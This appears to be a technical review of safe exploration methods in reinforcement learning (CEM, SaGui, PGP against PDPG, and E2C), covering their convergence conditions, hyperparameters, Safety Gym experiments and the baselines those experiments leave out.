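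The step-size condition η_ω ≤ μ does not carry over to CEM as stated. Qin and colleagues limit the density of each state directly, whereas CEM limits the total cost over an episode, and the units of cost affect which step sizes converge. In the three-room example with exact policy steps, the multiplier converged for step sizes below 22.2 when we counted cost per step. If we count cost per 100-step episode, the excess is 100 times as large and the agent responds 100 times as strongly to a change in the multiplier. The limit on the step size therefore falls to 0.0022, although μ is still 1. A step size of 0.5 would satisfy the stated condition but make the multiplier oscillate.

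Even if all the assumptions hold, the result bounds the error in the multiplier and the dual value, not the cost of the final policy. As in the Frank-Wolfe example, a policy can come close to the best Lagrangian value and still be well over budget. Qin and colleagues say that their algorithm does not guarantee that policies stay within the limits during training, and they observed occasional violations in early iterations.

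PDPG's bound on average overspending, (ω_K − ω₀)/(η_ω K) after K epochs, also holds for CEM's measured costs, without any of these assumptions. If ω rises from 0 to 10 over 500 epochs with a step size of 0.01, the agent has exceeded its budget by at most 2 units per episode on average. A user can compute this bound from the training log.

Wolf and colleagues group CEM with methods that are "heuristic in nature" and lack global convergence guarantees even in finite environments. This is a fair description of the complete algorithm, because the borrowed theorem assumes nearly optimal policies. A global guarantee would require a proof that the policy updates find such policies, like the proof for PGP. "Heuristic" fits CEM's multiplier update less well, since that update is a standard method for solving the dual problem.

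### Settings and signs of a bad choice

Yang gives the settings for five simulated environments. BasicNav is a two-dimensional area with a hazard in the middle. In MountainCar, a car must not go too far to the left, and in CartPole, a cart that balances a pole must stay within a certain region. PointGoal and CarButton place robots among several hazards. Each unsafe step has a cost of 1, and γ is 0.99 in all five environments.

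| Setting | BasicNav | MountainCar | CartPole | PointGoal | CarButton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbors k | 50 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Horizon T | 1,200 | 400 | 300 | 500 | 500 |
| Budget d per episode | 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| Budget as a share of steps (percent) | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 5 | 5 |
| Trust-region limit δ | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Policy step size | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
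| Multiplier step size η_ω | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Yang tested the effect of four settings, all in BasicNav:

- **Neighbors.** Values of k from 25 to 100 made little difference to coverage or cost. BasicNav has only two state variables, so this doesn't show that k = 4 is a safe choice for the 36 variables of PointGoal. A user can check by collecting several batches from the same policy. If the entropy estimate varies widely between them, k or the number of episodes is probably too small.
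- **Horizon.** With T = 400, coverage improved slowly. Longer episodes, up to 1,600 steps, made it harder for the agent to become safe. One likely reason is that a fixed budget becomes stricter as episodes get longer. Ten unsafe steps are 2.5 percent of a 400-step episode but only 0.6 percent of a 1,600-step one.
- **Trust region.** Yang tried limits from 0.1 to 5. A high limit made training unstable and could cause coverage to drop suddenly. With a low limit, cost fell very slowly, but the final policy was no worse.
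- **Discount factor.** Values from 0.1 to 0.99 gave similar results. At γ = 0.1, a cost two steps ahead has a weight of only 1 percent, so the agent evidently learned to avoid the hazard from almost immediate costs. The test therefore provides little evidence about tasks in which damage follows long after the action that caused it.

Yang did not vary the two step sizes or the budget in these tests. The policy step size is too large if the first gradient step of an epoch already crosses the trust-region limit. If all 30 steps leave the policy far inside the limit, a larger step size would probably speed up training.

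As with PDPG, too small a multiplier step size corrects budget violations slowly, and too large a step size makes the cost oscillate around the budget. If ω keeps rising while the cost stays level above d, the budget may be lower than any policy can achieve, or the discounted cost term may not capture a delayed hazard.

A small budget also makes the multiplier slow to fall after high early costs. Average cost cannot be negative, so ω can decrease by at most η_ωd per epoch, but its increase has no comparable limit. If the MountainCar agent incurs a cost of 10 per episode for its first ten epochs, with a budget of 0.5, ω rises by 0.95 and can then fall by only 0.005 per epoch. Returning to its starting value takes at least 190 of the 300 training epochs. In PointGoal, ten epochs at a cost of 100 raise ω by 7.5, but it can return to its starting value in 30 epochs because the budget is 25.

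While the multiplier is too high, the agent's cost is close to zero and its coverage is poor. This can look like a budget that is too strict, but a multiplier that is still recovering falls steadily from epoch to epoch in the training log. PDPG's cap on the multiplier would shorten the recovery, but CEM has no cap.

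## What the CEM experiments show about coverage and safety

Nothing guarantees that CEM's policy updates come close to the best policy, so the evidence for the algorithm comes from experiments. Yang and Spaan trained it in five simulated environments and compared it with three other algorithms. They then tested whether its policies could help a second agent learn a task safely.

### Five environments and three baselines

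BasicNav, MountainCar and CartPole are simple environments with one unsafe region each. PointGoal and CarButton are harder and come from Safety Gym, a collection of simulated robot tasks for research on safe reinforcement learning. PointGoal has a small robot, eight hazards and a vase. CarButton has a car-like robot, three buttons, three fixed hazards and three moving obstacles called gremlins. Their built-in tasks are to reach a goal and to press the right button, but the exploring agent gets no reward for these tasks. Each algorithm ran ten times with different random seeds.

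Yang gives the budgets and settings as numbers but shows the entropy and cost results only as curves. The labeled axis ranges indicate the rough scale of the results.

| Environment | State variables | Budget (unsafe steps per episode) | Training steps per run | Cost axis | Entropy axis (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BasicNav | 2 | 10 of 1,200 | 4.8 million | 0 to 400 | −1.5 to 1.5 |
| MountainCar | 2 | 0.5 of 400 | 2.4 million | 0 to 20 | −4.5 to −2 |
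| CartPole | 4 | 5 of 300 | 1.8 million | 0 to 200 | −2 to 4 |
| PointGoal | 36 | 25 of 500 | 5 million | 0 to 200 | −25 to 0 |
| CarButton | 56 | 25 of 500 | 5 million | 0 to 100 | −30 to 0 |

One baseline is MEPOL, which uses the same settings as CEM but has no cost budget. It shows how widely the same kind of learner explores without that constraint.

The other two baselines use SAC-λ, another name for SAC-Lagrangian, which maximizes reward and policy entropy while keeping expected cost within a budget. One version gets no reward at all, so it only tries to act as randomly as it safely can. The other gets a bonus for reaching states far from those it has already visited:

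$$r(s)=\ln\big(1+\lVert s-s_{k\text{-NN}}\rVert\big),$$

where s_k-NN is the k-th nearest neighbor of s among the visited states.

### Coverage and cost by environment

CEM was the only algorithm that finished within budget and also explored widely. MEPOL explored widely in every environment but did not stay within budget. Both versions of SAC-λ learned safe policies, even in the Safety Gym tasks. The entropy of both versions rose clearly in MountainCar and CartPole, but they covered little in BasicNav, PointGoal and CarButton. The version with the bonus generally did better than the one without.

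Yang and Spaan also show heat maps of the states that the final policies visited in the three simple environments. CEM covered the safe regions well, while the SAC-λ agents left large parts of them unvisited, especially in BasicNav and CartPole. The heat maps are useful evidence because they don't depend on the nearest-neighbor entropy estimate that CEM maximizes.

In CartPole, SAC-λ's entropy rose a good deal, but the heat maps show poor coverage. The entropy estimate appears to use all four state variables, while the heat maps show only the cart's position and the pole's angle. The agents may therefore have gained entropy by moving at many different speeds within a small range of positions and angles.

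SAC-λ without a reward probably did badly in BasicNav because random actions move an agent around a map slowly. An agent that takes 1,200 independent random steps typically ends up only about 35 step lengths from where it started. In CartPole, by contrast, small random pushes can tip the pole and lead to many different states.

The bonus may have been too weak to change this. If neighboring states in BasicNav are 0.05 units apart, doubling that distance raises the agent's bonus by only 0.05, although it raises the entropy of the agent's visits by 2 ln 2, or 1.39 nats. Yang also rewarded policy entropy with a weight of 0.2, so doubling the spread of a single action variable added 0.14 to the reward. At such distances, the agent gains more by acting randomly than by spreading out its visits. Multiplying the bonus by a larger constant might have produced a stronger baseline.

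The baselines also had smaller neural networks. In BasicNav, CEM's policy network had two layers of 300 units, while the SAC-λ networks had two layers of 32. Network size alone is unlikely to explain the large differences in the heat maps, since a network with 32 units per layer can represent a simple route around one hazard. But Yang tuned CEM's number of neighbors by hand and used the same policy-entropy weight for SAC-λ in all five environments, so the experiments don't show how well a carefully tuned SAC-λ would do.

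### How safe the policies were

Yang and Spaan report that CEM's final policies met their budgets, but the scale of the cost plots is too coarse to check this closely. In each of the three simple environments, the budget takes up only 2.5 percent of the cost axis. In BasicNav, a cost of 8 is within budget and a cost of 12 exceeds it, but they are only 1 percent of the axis apart. The curves also average all ten runs, so they don't show how many runs ended within budget or how often a single episode far exceeded it.

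CEM does not limit the total cost accumulated during training, which can be large. If a BasicNav agent spent 200 steps per episode in the hazard during the first 20 epochs, it would take 80,000 unsafe steps, twice as many as a policy exactly at the budget would take over all 200 epochs.

Yang accepts this because CEM is meant for a laboratory or simulator, where unsafe actions do no lasting harm. But he also motivates his work by noting that many real problems lack an accurate enough simulator. A designer using CEM therefore needs a training environment that reproduces the hazards accurately, even if it leaves out other parts of the real task.

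### What entropy measures in the Safety Gym tasks

The robots in PointGoal and CarButton have a simulated lidar, which indicates how close objects are in each direction relative to the robot, but they do not observe their own positions. In PointGoal, the lidar gives eight readings each for the goal, the hazards and the vase, which make up 24 of the 36 state variables. In CarButton, lidar readings make up 32 of 56. The remaining variables presumably describe the robot's own motion.

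Yang and Spaan don't mention selecting variables for the entropy estimate. If the estimate uses all of them, high entropy means varied sensor readings, which is not quite the same as visiting many places. A robot that spins on the spot gets varied readings because the directions of objects relative to it change. The published configuration also fixes no object positions, so the layout probably changes between episodes, and even a robot that barely moves would then get different readings in each one.

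Heat maps would help settle this, but there are none for PointGoal or CarButton. A single map of the floor would show whether the robot moves around, as would the number of floor cells it enters per episode. Because the layouts change, the map would not show whether the robot avoids hazards.

There is also no reference maximum for the entropy in 36 or 56 dimensions. MEPOL's entropy is only a rough guide, because MEPOL is approximate and ignores the budget.

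We can, however, estimate how much the PointGoal budget should reduce coverage of positions on the floor. The configuration places the objects in a square three units wide, and each of the eight hazards has a radius of 0.2, so the hazards cover at most 11 percent of the square. A robot that covered the square evenly would spend up to 56 of its 500 steps in hazards, about twice the budget of 25. Cutting this to 25 steps and spreading the rest evenly over the safe floor would lower the entropy of its position by only 0.02 nats. Avoiding the hazards completely would lower it by 0.12 nats.

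This estimate ignores detours around hazards, and the robot may be able to leave the square, since the configuration includes no walls. Even so, the estimate suggests that staying safe should reduce coverage only slightly in PointGoal. The SAC-λ agents' poor coverage is probably due to how they explore rather than to the budget.

The configuration also shows that PointGoal tests safety more narrowly than its description suggests. Yang and Spaan say the robot should avoid the hazards and the vase, but the published settings enable a cost only for the hazards, so the robot can apparently hit the vase without incurring any cost.

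Yang and Spaan say that harder problems will require a more abstract state space in which entropy is easier to estimate. For these robots, an obvious choice would be the robot's position on the floor, which a simulator can provide during training even if the robot's sensors cannot measure it.

### Comparisons that are missing

The most useful missing baseline is MEPOL with a fixed penalty on cost. Without it, the results show that penalizing cost makes the agent safer but not that adjusting the penalty helps.

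One could measure the benefit of adjusting the multiplier by training a new agent with the multiplier fixed at its final value from a CEM run. If the new agent did equally well, CEM's advantage would be that it finds the right value within a single run. If it did worse, changing the multiplier during training would matter in its own right.

The experiments also don't include a method with a convergence guarantee. Such methods may not scale to 36 variables, but BasicNav has only two. Solving the convex program on a 50 by 50 grid with estimated transition probabilities would show roughly how far CEM falls short of the best entropy within the budget.

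Yang and Spaan mention another candidate, a constrained version of the cross-entropy method, which searches for good policies by sampling many and keeping the best. They say it could be extended to their problem but that nobody has tested it with state entropy as the objective.

### Using the policy as a guide

A policy that covers the state space safely is useful mainly if it helps with a later task. Yang and Spaan tested this with SaGui ("safe guide"), a framework from *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*. A guide first learns to explore without a reward in a controlled environment. After the designer reveals the task, the guide's policy stays fixed and a second policy, the student, learns to solve the task under a safety budget that also applies during training.

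The guide helps in two ways. One is imitation. The student learns with SAC-λ, which maximizes the discounted sum of

$$r(s,a)-\omega\,c(s,a)+\omega\ln\frac{\pi_G(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)}-\alpha\ln\pi(a\mid s),$$

where π is the student's policy, π_G is the guide's, α is the weight on randomness and ω is the multiplier on cost. The third term penalizes the student for choosing actions that the guide would rarely choose. If the student takes an action with probability 0.6 and the guide would take it with probability 0.05, the penalty is 2.5ω. While the student is over budget, ω grows and the student stays close to the guide. Once the student is safe, ω falls and the student can concentrate on the task.

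The other is recovery, which SaGui calls control-switch. In each episode, the student acts until its first unsafe step, and the guide then takes over until the episode ends. Suppose the guide averages 25 unsafe steps in a 500-step episode and the student's first unsafe step is step 100. The guide then adds about 20 unsafe steps in the remaining 400, for a total of about 21.

This calculation assumes that the guide is as safe after a takeover as it is from an ordinary start. In the original SaGui, Yang trains the guide to keep its expected future cost low from all states in its training data, so that it can also recover from an unsafe one. CEM limits only the average cost of whole episodes from the usual starting states, so a CEM guide might do worse when it takes over in the middle of a hazard.

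The original tests of SaGui show that recovery matters. A student that collected all the data itself eventually became safe but exceeded its budget early in training. When only the guide collected data, training was safe, but the student did not learn a good, safe policy for the task. The student needs to learn from its own actions while the guide limits the damage.

*Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* reports that, in the same tests, agents that started a later task with a pretrained exploration policy were no safer than agents that started from scratch, and were sometimes worse. One likely reason is that an agent quickly changes its policy when it receives a new reward and loses its safe behavior. A separate guide keeps that behavior because it doesn't learn from the new reward. However, the pretraining in these tests used a simple movement bonus, not state entropy.

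### Results of the transfer test

Yang and Spaan compared guides trained by CEM, MEPOL and SAC-λ without a reward, along with a student that had no guide. They used only PointGoal and CarButton. After each epoch they measured the student's average reward over 100 test episodes, but they took the cost figures from the data collected during training. They again published the results only as curves.

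| Guide | Recovery | Reward on the task | Cost during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEM | On | Rises quickly | Safe |
| MEPOL | Off | Rises quickly | No clear improvement over no guide |
| SAC-λ without a reward | On | Worse than with no guide | Safe |
| None | None | Reference | Reference |

The CEM guide was the only one that helped with both reward and safety. The SAC-λ guide probably slowed learning because it explored so little. Each time it took over, the rest of the episode would provide few new experiences, and imitating the guide would hold the student back further.

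The comparison with MEPOL is less clear because Yang and Spaan switched off recovery for the MEPOL guide. In the conference paper, they say they did this for a fair comparison, while in the dissertation, Yang says it was to avoid worse results from an unsafe guide. The decision makes sense in practice, since a guide that covered the PointGoal square evenly would be poor at recovery. It would spend about 11 percent of its steps in hazards, so after a takeover at step 100 it would bring the total cost to about 45.

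The CEM and MEPOL guides differ both in their policies and in whether SaGui uses them for recovery. In the original SaGui tests, even a safe guide did not keep the student within budget early in training when recovery was off, so some of the CEM guide's safety advantage may come from recovery alone. Testing the CEM guide without recovery would separate the two effects. If its student were still safer than MEPOL's, the difference would have to come from what the student learned by imitation.

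Imitation also puts the MEPOL guide at a disadvantage. When the student exceeds its budget, the growing multiplier pulls it toward the guide. This helps when the guide is safe, but the MEPOL guide is unsafe too. The result therefore doesn't show that wide exploration is harmful in general, only that an unsafe policy is a poor guide for a student that is over budget.

The costs in this test are those of whichever policy was acting. With a CEM guide, the student acts until its first mistake and the guide acts afterward, so a low cost shows that training was safe but not that the student would be safe alone. The CEM test did not measure the student separately. Yang did so in the original SaGui tests, which used a different guide, and found that the student became safe.

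Yang and Spaan also did not include the guide from the original SaGui tests in the CEM test. That guide earned a reward for the distance it moved at each step, which is much simpler to compute than state entropy. In one of the original tests, which had the same objects as PointGoal (a small robot, eight hazards and a vase), the student stayed safe throughout and quickly learned to do well. Without the comparison, we don't know whether maximizing state entropy produces a better guide than rewarding movement. Since entropy estimates in high dimensions are unreliable, the simpler guide might do just as well in these tasks.

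The learning curves do not count the guide's training, which takes 5 million steps in each of the two environments. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* argues that these steps become negligible when one guide serves many tasks. The argument is reasonable, but Yang and Spaan tried only one task per environment. The lidar in PointGoal and CarButton also includes readings for the goal, so a guide that seeks varied readings has some incentive to approach the goal even without a reward. A fairer test of whether a guide is generally useful would give the same guide several tasks, including some with objects it could not sense during training.

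### Replications and later uses

No one appears to have independently replicated the CEM results. Later papers mostly cite the algorithm as related work. *The Limits of Pure Exploration in POMDPs* (2024), which concerns agents that observe only part of their state, lists it among its references. Wolf and colleagues mention it alongside work by Tiboni and colleagues, who maximize entropy to vary a simulator's properties as widely as possible while limiting how often the robot fails, so that its policy will also work on a real machine.

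*Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration* comes closer because it encourages several cooperating agents to seek varied observations under safety constraints. Its argument against maximizing policy entropy is consistent with the poor coverage of SAC-λ without a reward. But its method and tasks differ from CEM's, so it supports the general idea without testing CEM.

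## What later experiments show: penalty against primal-dual training

The CEM experiments did not include any method with a convergence guarantee. Wolf and colleagues later compared two such methods. Their own, PGP, adds a fixed squared penalty for exceeding the cost limits, while PDPG adjusts the weight on cost during training. PGP stayed within its limits more reliably and explored more widely. How far this result generalizes depends on the tasks and on how well they tuned PDPG.

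### A grid world with four holes

The agent starts in one corner of a grid, and a run ends when it reaches the opposite corner. Four tiles in the middle are holes. Each step in a hole has a cost of 50, and every other step has a cost of −0.001. With these costs, the budget allows only about 0.002 percent of steps to be in holes. Wolf and colleagues trained each method with ten random seeds, then counted how many policies from the last 1,000 epochs met the constraint to within each of two tolerances.

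| Average cost at most | Time in holes this allows | PGP policies within it (percent) | PDPG policies within it (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 percent, or 1 step in 500 | 97.21 | 65.33 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 percent, or 1 step in 4,500 | 92.43 | 51.01 |

PDPG's training curves swing back and forth across the limit. Such swings would put it over the limit about half the time, which is consistent with its 51 percent. Exceeding the limit did not give PDPG better coverage. Its final policy left part of the grid unexplored, while PGP's entropy ended only slightly below that of an agent trained without a constraint.

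The percentages pool 10,000 policies per method, but neighboring policies in a run differ by a single update, so the evidence amounts to ten runs. PGP's 97.21 percent could come from one run that exceeded the looser tolerance 28 percent of the time and nine that never did.

Both methods used eight runs per update, which also makes such low costs hard to measure. If Wolf and colleagues measured the cost on those runs and γ was 0.99, a single early step in a hole would add about 0.06 to the average. A policy would then usually pass the strict test only if none of its eight runs entered a hole. A policy that enters a hole in one run out of 20 would have a true cost of about 0.024, more than twice the strict tolerance, but would still pass about 66 percent of the time.

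### Swinging up a pole on a short track

In SafeCartpole, a motor pushes a cart along a track, and a pole hangs from the cart. The agent should keep the cart within 2 units of the center. A run lasts 10 seconds, or 1,000 steps.

Wolf and colleagues treat swinging the pole up as a sign of good coverage. Small pushes only rock the pole through the lower half of its circle. To reach the upper half, the agent must build up speed over several swings, which takes the system through many positions, angles and velocities. Covering the full circle of angles evenly, rather than half of it, adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the entropy, before counting any gain from the velocities.

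Swinging the pole up makes it harder to stay within the position limit because the motor acts only on the cart. Every push that adds energy to the pole also moves the cart, and longer pushes raise the pole sooner but use more track. An agent that leaves the pole hanging can easily stay near the center.

| Share of policies in the last 500 epochs, 5 seeds (percent) | PGP | PDPG |
|---|---|---|
| Pole up for more than 1 step | 87.23 | 59.47 |
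| Pole up for more than 60 steps | 86.11 | 41.64 |
| Cost at most 0.1 | 96.89 | 70.03 |
| Cost at most 0.01 | 94.49 | 53.33 |

Sixty steps are only 0.6 seconds, so the second row does not require the agent to balance the pole for long. The table doesn't give the share of policies that were both safe and exploratory, but its separate figures imply that at least 80.6 percent of PGP's policies met the strict cost tolerance and kept the pole up for more than 60 steps. For PDPG, the share was at most 41.6 percent. PGP therefore produced a larger share of policies that were both safe and exploratory.

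In the PGP run that Wolf and colleagues describe in detail, entropy jumped around iteration 1,000, when the agent began to explore both sides of the track symmetrically. The agent then learned to push with full force in one direction and then the other. Later policies took the cart almost to the position limit, because using more track let the agent swing the pole up faster. Theory predicts this behavior for an agent with a binding budget.

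The cart's tolerances cannot be read as distances. The cart's cost is the distance beyond the limit, but the published average constraint value for one setting is −13.72, even though a cart that never leaves the center is only 2 units inside the limit. The extra density factor that may inflate the entropy values also applies to the costs. Wolf and colleagues also record signed distances, which are negative inside the limit. If the percentages use these, time near the center offsets time beyond the limit, and some policies that count as safe may still cross it.

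Training took a lot of data, about 49 million steps per run (the listed 3,000 iterations at 16,384 steps each). CEM used 1.8 million steps in its own CartPole environment, but the two tasks differ too much to compare efficiency directly.

### Exploring within reach of a reference policy

PointMass, which tests a different kind of constraint, has the agent move a point around a square 2 units wide. Wolf and colleagues first used the standard algorithm SAC to train a reference policy that drives the point to the center. They then used PGP to train a policy that maximizes entropy while keeping that policy's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference within a budget of 2, 20 or 200.

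Over 30 starting positions, the reference policy spent most of its time near the center. As the budget grew, PGP covered the square more evenly and its actions differed more from those of the reference. Suppose the reference policy's positions follow a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1 in every direction. Covering the square evenly would then require a divergence of about 29 nats, ignoring any difference in actions, so a budget of 20 would restrict the agent but a budget of 200 would not.

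A similar test in the grid world limited the Euclidean distance from a policy that goes right along the edge and then down. Again, a looser limit gave higher entropy. Both tests show that PGP can handle constraints other than a cost, but neither is evidence about safety, because staying close to a reference policy prevents damage only if the reference itself is safe.

### What the penalty weight changes

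Wolf and colleagues also varied the penalty weight β. In the grid world, a heavier penalty lowered the violation and had little effect on the final entropy, but it slowed training.

| Penalty weight β | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs until convergence | 2,200 | 2,800 | 3,500 | 5,000 | 7,000 | 10,000 |

Increasing the weight 20,000-fold made training take about 4.5 times as long. A designer can therefore set the penalty too high without losing much, at least in this environment.

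For the cart, the evidence is weaker. Average entropy was 798, 826, 787 and 818 for weights of 10, 50, 100 and 200, with no clear trend. But each weight had only five seeds, and the standard deviations ranged from 211 to 246. If the runs were independent, a 95 percent interval for the difference between two weights would be about ±330, or 40 percent of the average entropy. The penalty weight could therefore have a substantial effect that is undetectable with so few runs. The spread also means some runs explored much less than others with the same settings.

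Most of PGP's policies met both tolerances, which is puzzling because the smallest penalty weights should be too small to enforce them. PGP's grid-world policy in the comparison used β = 0.005. At that weight, an agent that spends 1 percent of its time in holes, and so is over budget by 0.5, incurs a penalty of only 0.00125 nats. If the grid has 8 by 8 tiles, visiting the holes that often would add about 0.03 nats of entropy, over 20 times the penalty. The policy with the best penalized objective would therefore exceed both tolerances by a wide margin.

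Perhaps few batches contain a hole once the early penalties have driven the agent away, so the policy gradient does little to draw it back. The software may also scale entropy or cost differently from the published formulas. If the first explanation is right, PGP's safety in this test depends partly on how training proceeded, and a longer run or larger batches could bring the agent back to the holes.

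Wolf and colleagues also lowered the cost of a hole from 50 to 2 and made the penalty weights 25 times as large. With a squared penalty, the equivalent weights would have been about 625 times as large. The test therefore confirms that a smaller cost needs a larger weight, but not that the two are inversely proportional.

### How strong a rival PDPG was

Wolf and colleagues chose PDPG's settings themselves, so the baseline may not have been tuned as well as it could be. They did search widely in the grid world, trying seven step sizes for the policy, seven for the Lagrange multiplier, seven settings for averaging past estimates and three batch sizes, or 1,029 combinations if they ran them all. But the best step size for the multiplier, 0.001, was the smallest they tried, so an even smaller one might have worked better.

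The grid world is also a hard case for PDPG. A policy that never enters a hole stays under budget by only 0.001, and PDPG's guarantees weaken as this margin shrinks. On the published cost scale, one update can raise the Lagrange multiplier by up to 0.05 but lower it by at most 0.000001. A multiplier that rises too far will stay too high for the rest of training, which may explain why PDPG explored less of the grid.

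It does not explain why violations continued, since a high Lagrange multiplier should keep the agent out of the holes. The violations may come from noise in the small batches, or from the policy update in the variance-reduced version of PDPG, which takes steps of equal length even close to the optimum. A test with a larger budget and a shrinking policy step would show how much of the instability comes from the multiplier.

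For the continuous tasks, Wolf and colleagues gave both methods the same policy network, density model, amount of data and number of seeds. PGP's convergence theorem does not cover these tasks, so the evidence for its success there is only experimental. The state has two variables in PointMass and four in SafeCartpole, compared with 36 and 56 in the harder CEM tests, where the larger state makes fitting a density much more difficult.

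The comparison also lacks CEM and more stable multiplier methods, such as those that Ding and colleagues developed for ordinary rewards. The experiments therefore support PGP over PDPG, but they don't establish that fixed penalties are better than learned multipliers in general. Wolf and colleagues have published their code, so others can add the missing methods.

None of PDPG's own experiments maximizes entropy, so they do not settle the matter. In the test from *Policy-based Primal-Dual Methods for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, the agent had two good routes around an unsafe region and learned to take the one closer to the demonstration.

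In the later grid tests by Ying and colleagues, the shaded bands show variation across settings rather than random seeds. Those settings include different limits on the distance from the demonstration (0.001 to 0.05 on the smaller grid), so the average violation combines results from strict and loose constraints.

The two groups also disagree about averaging past estimates, which sped up learning for Ying and colleagues but had no benefit that Wolf and colleagues could find. One likely reason is that Ying and colleagues compared it with updates based on a single run, while Wolf and colleagues used at least eight runs per update. Using more runs makes each estimate less noisy, so averaging has less noise to remove.

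### Several agents with a shared safety limit

*Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration* tests a related method, E2C, on teams of agents. E2C maximizes a team's task reward while keeping costs such as collisions below a limit, and gives each agent a bonus for varied observations. It builds on MAPPO, a widely used multi-agent policy-gradient method, and adds a learned multiplier on cost.

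E2C's objective differs from constrained state-entropy maximization in three ways:

- Entropy is usually a means to a task. In two simulated walking robots, for example, the bonus has a weight of 0.3 and adds to the task reward. In three small games with moving particles, the agents trained on the bonus alone, which is closer to exploration without a task.
- The bonus rewards variety within one episode. In simple environments, it is 1 divided by the number of times the agent has made the same observation in that episode. Over 80 steps, 80 different observations earn 80 points, while alternating between two earns only about 8.6. Unlike a bonus based on lifetime counts, it does not fade over training.
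- Each agent earns the bonus for its own observations. Two rovers that follow the same route can both earn a high bonus, although together they cover no more ground than one.

The safety limit can apply to each agent separately or to the whole team. With a team limit, one agent can have more collisions if the others have fewer. In the comparison, each agent's separate limit was the team limit divided by the number of agents.

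The largest safety gain came in a task where several rovers must observe the same point at once. E2C earned about as much reward as unconstrained MAPPO, at about half the cost. The claim that E2C reduces unsafe behavior by up to 50 percent comes from this result. Because the baseline had no safety limit, the figure combines the effect of the constraint with that of the bonus.

Comparisons with other constrained agents better isolate the effect of the bonus. In the test with six rovers, where each observation required two rovers and the strict limit was 2, agents that maximized policy entropy earned the least reward and failed to meet the limit. Agents without an entropy term had slightly fewer collisions than E2C but earned much less reward. In two of the particle games, agents without the bonus often stood still early in training to avoid collisions and then failed the task. These results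 support rewarding varied observations instead of random actions, but the plots show only reward and cost, not how evenly the agents covered their environment.

Team limits helped more as the number of rovers grew, but in two of the particle games they did no better than separate limits. The shorter conference version, *Safe Entropic Agents under Team Constraints* (Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues, 2025), repeats the 50 percent figure but plots only two particle games. E2C earned more reward than the constrained baseline in both games, and E2C with a team limit did best in one.
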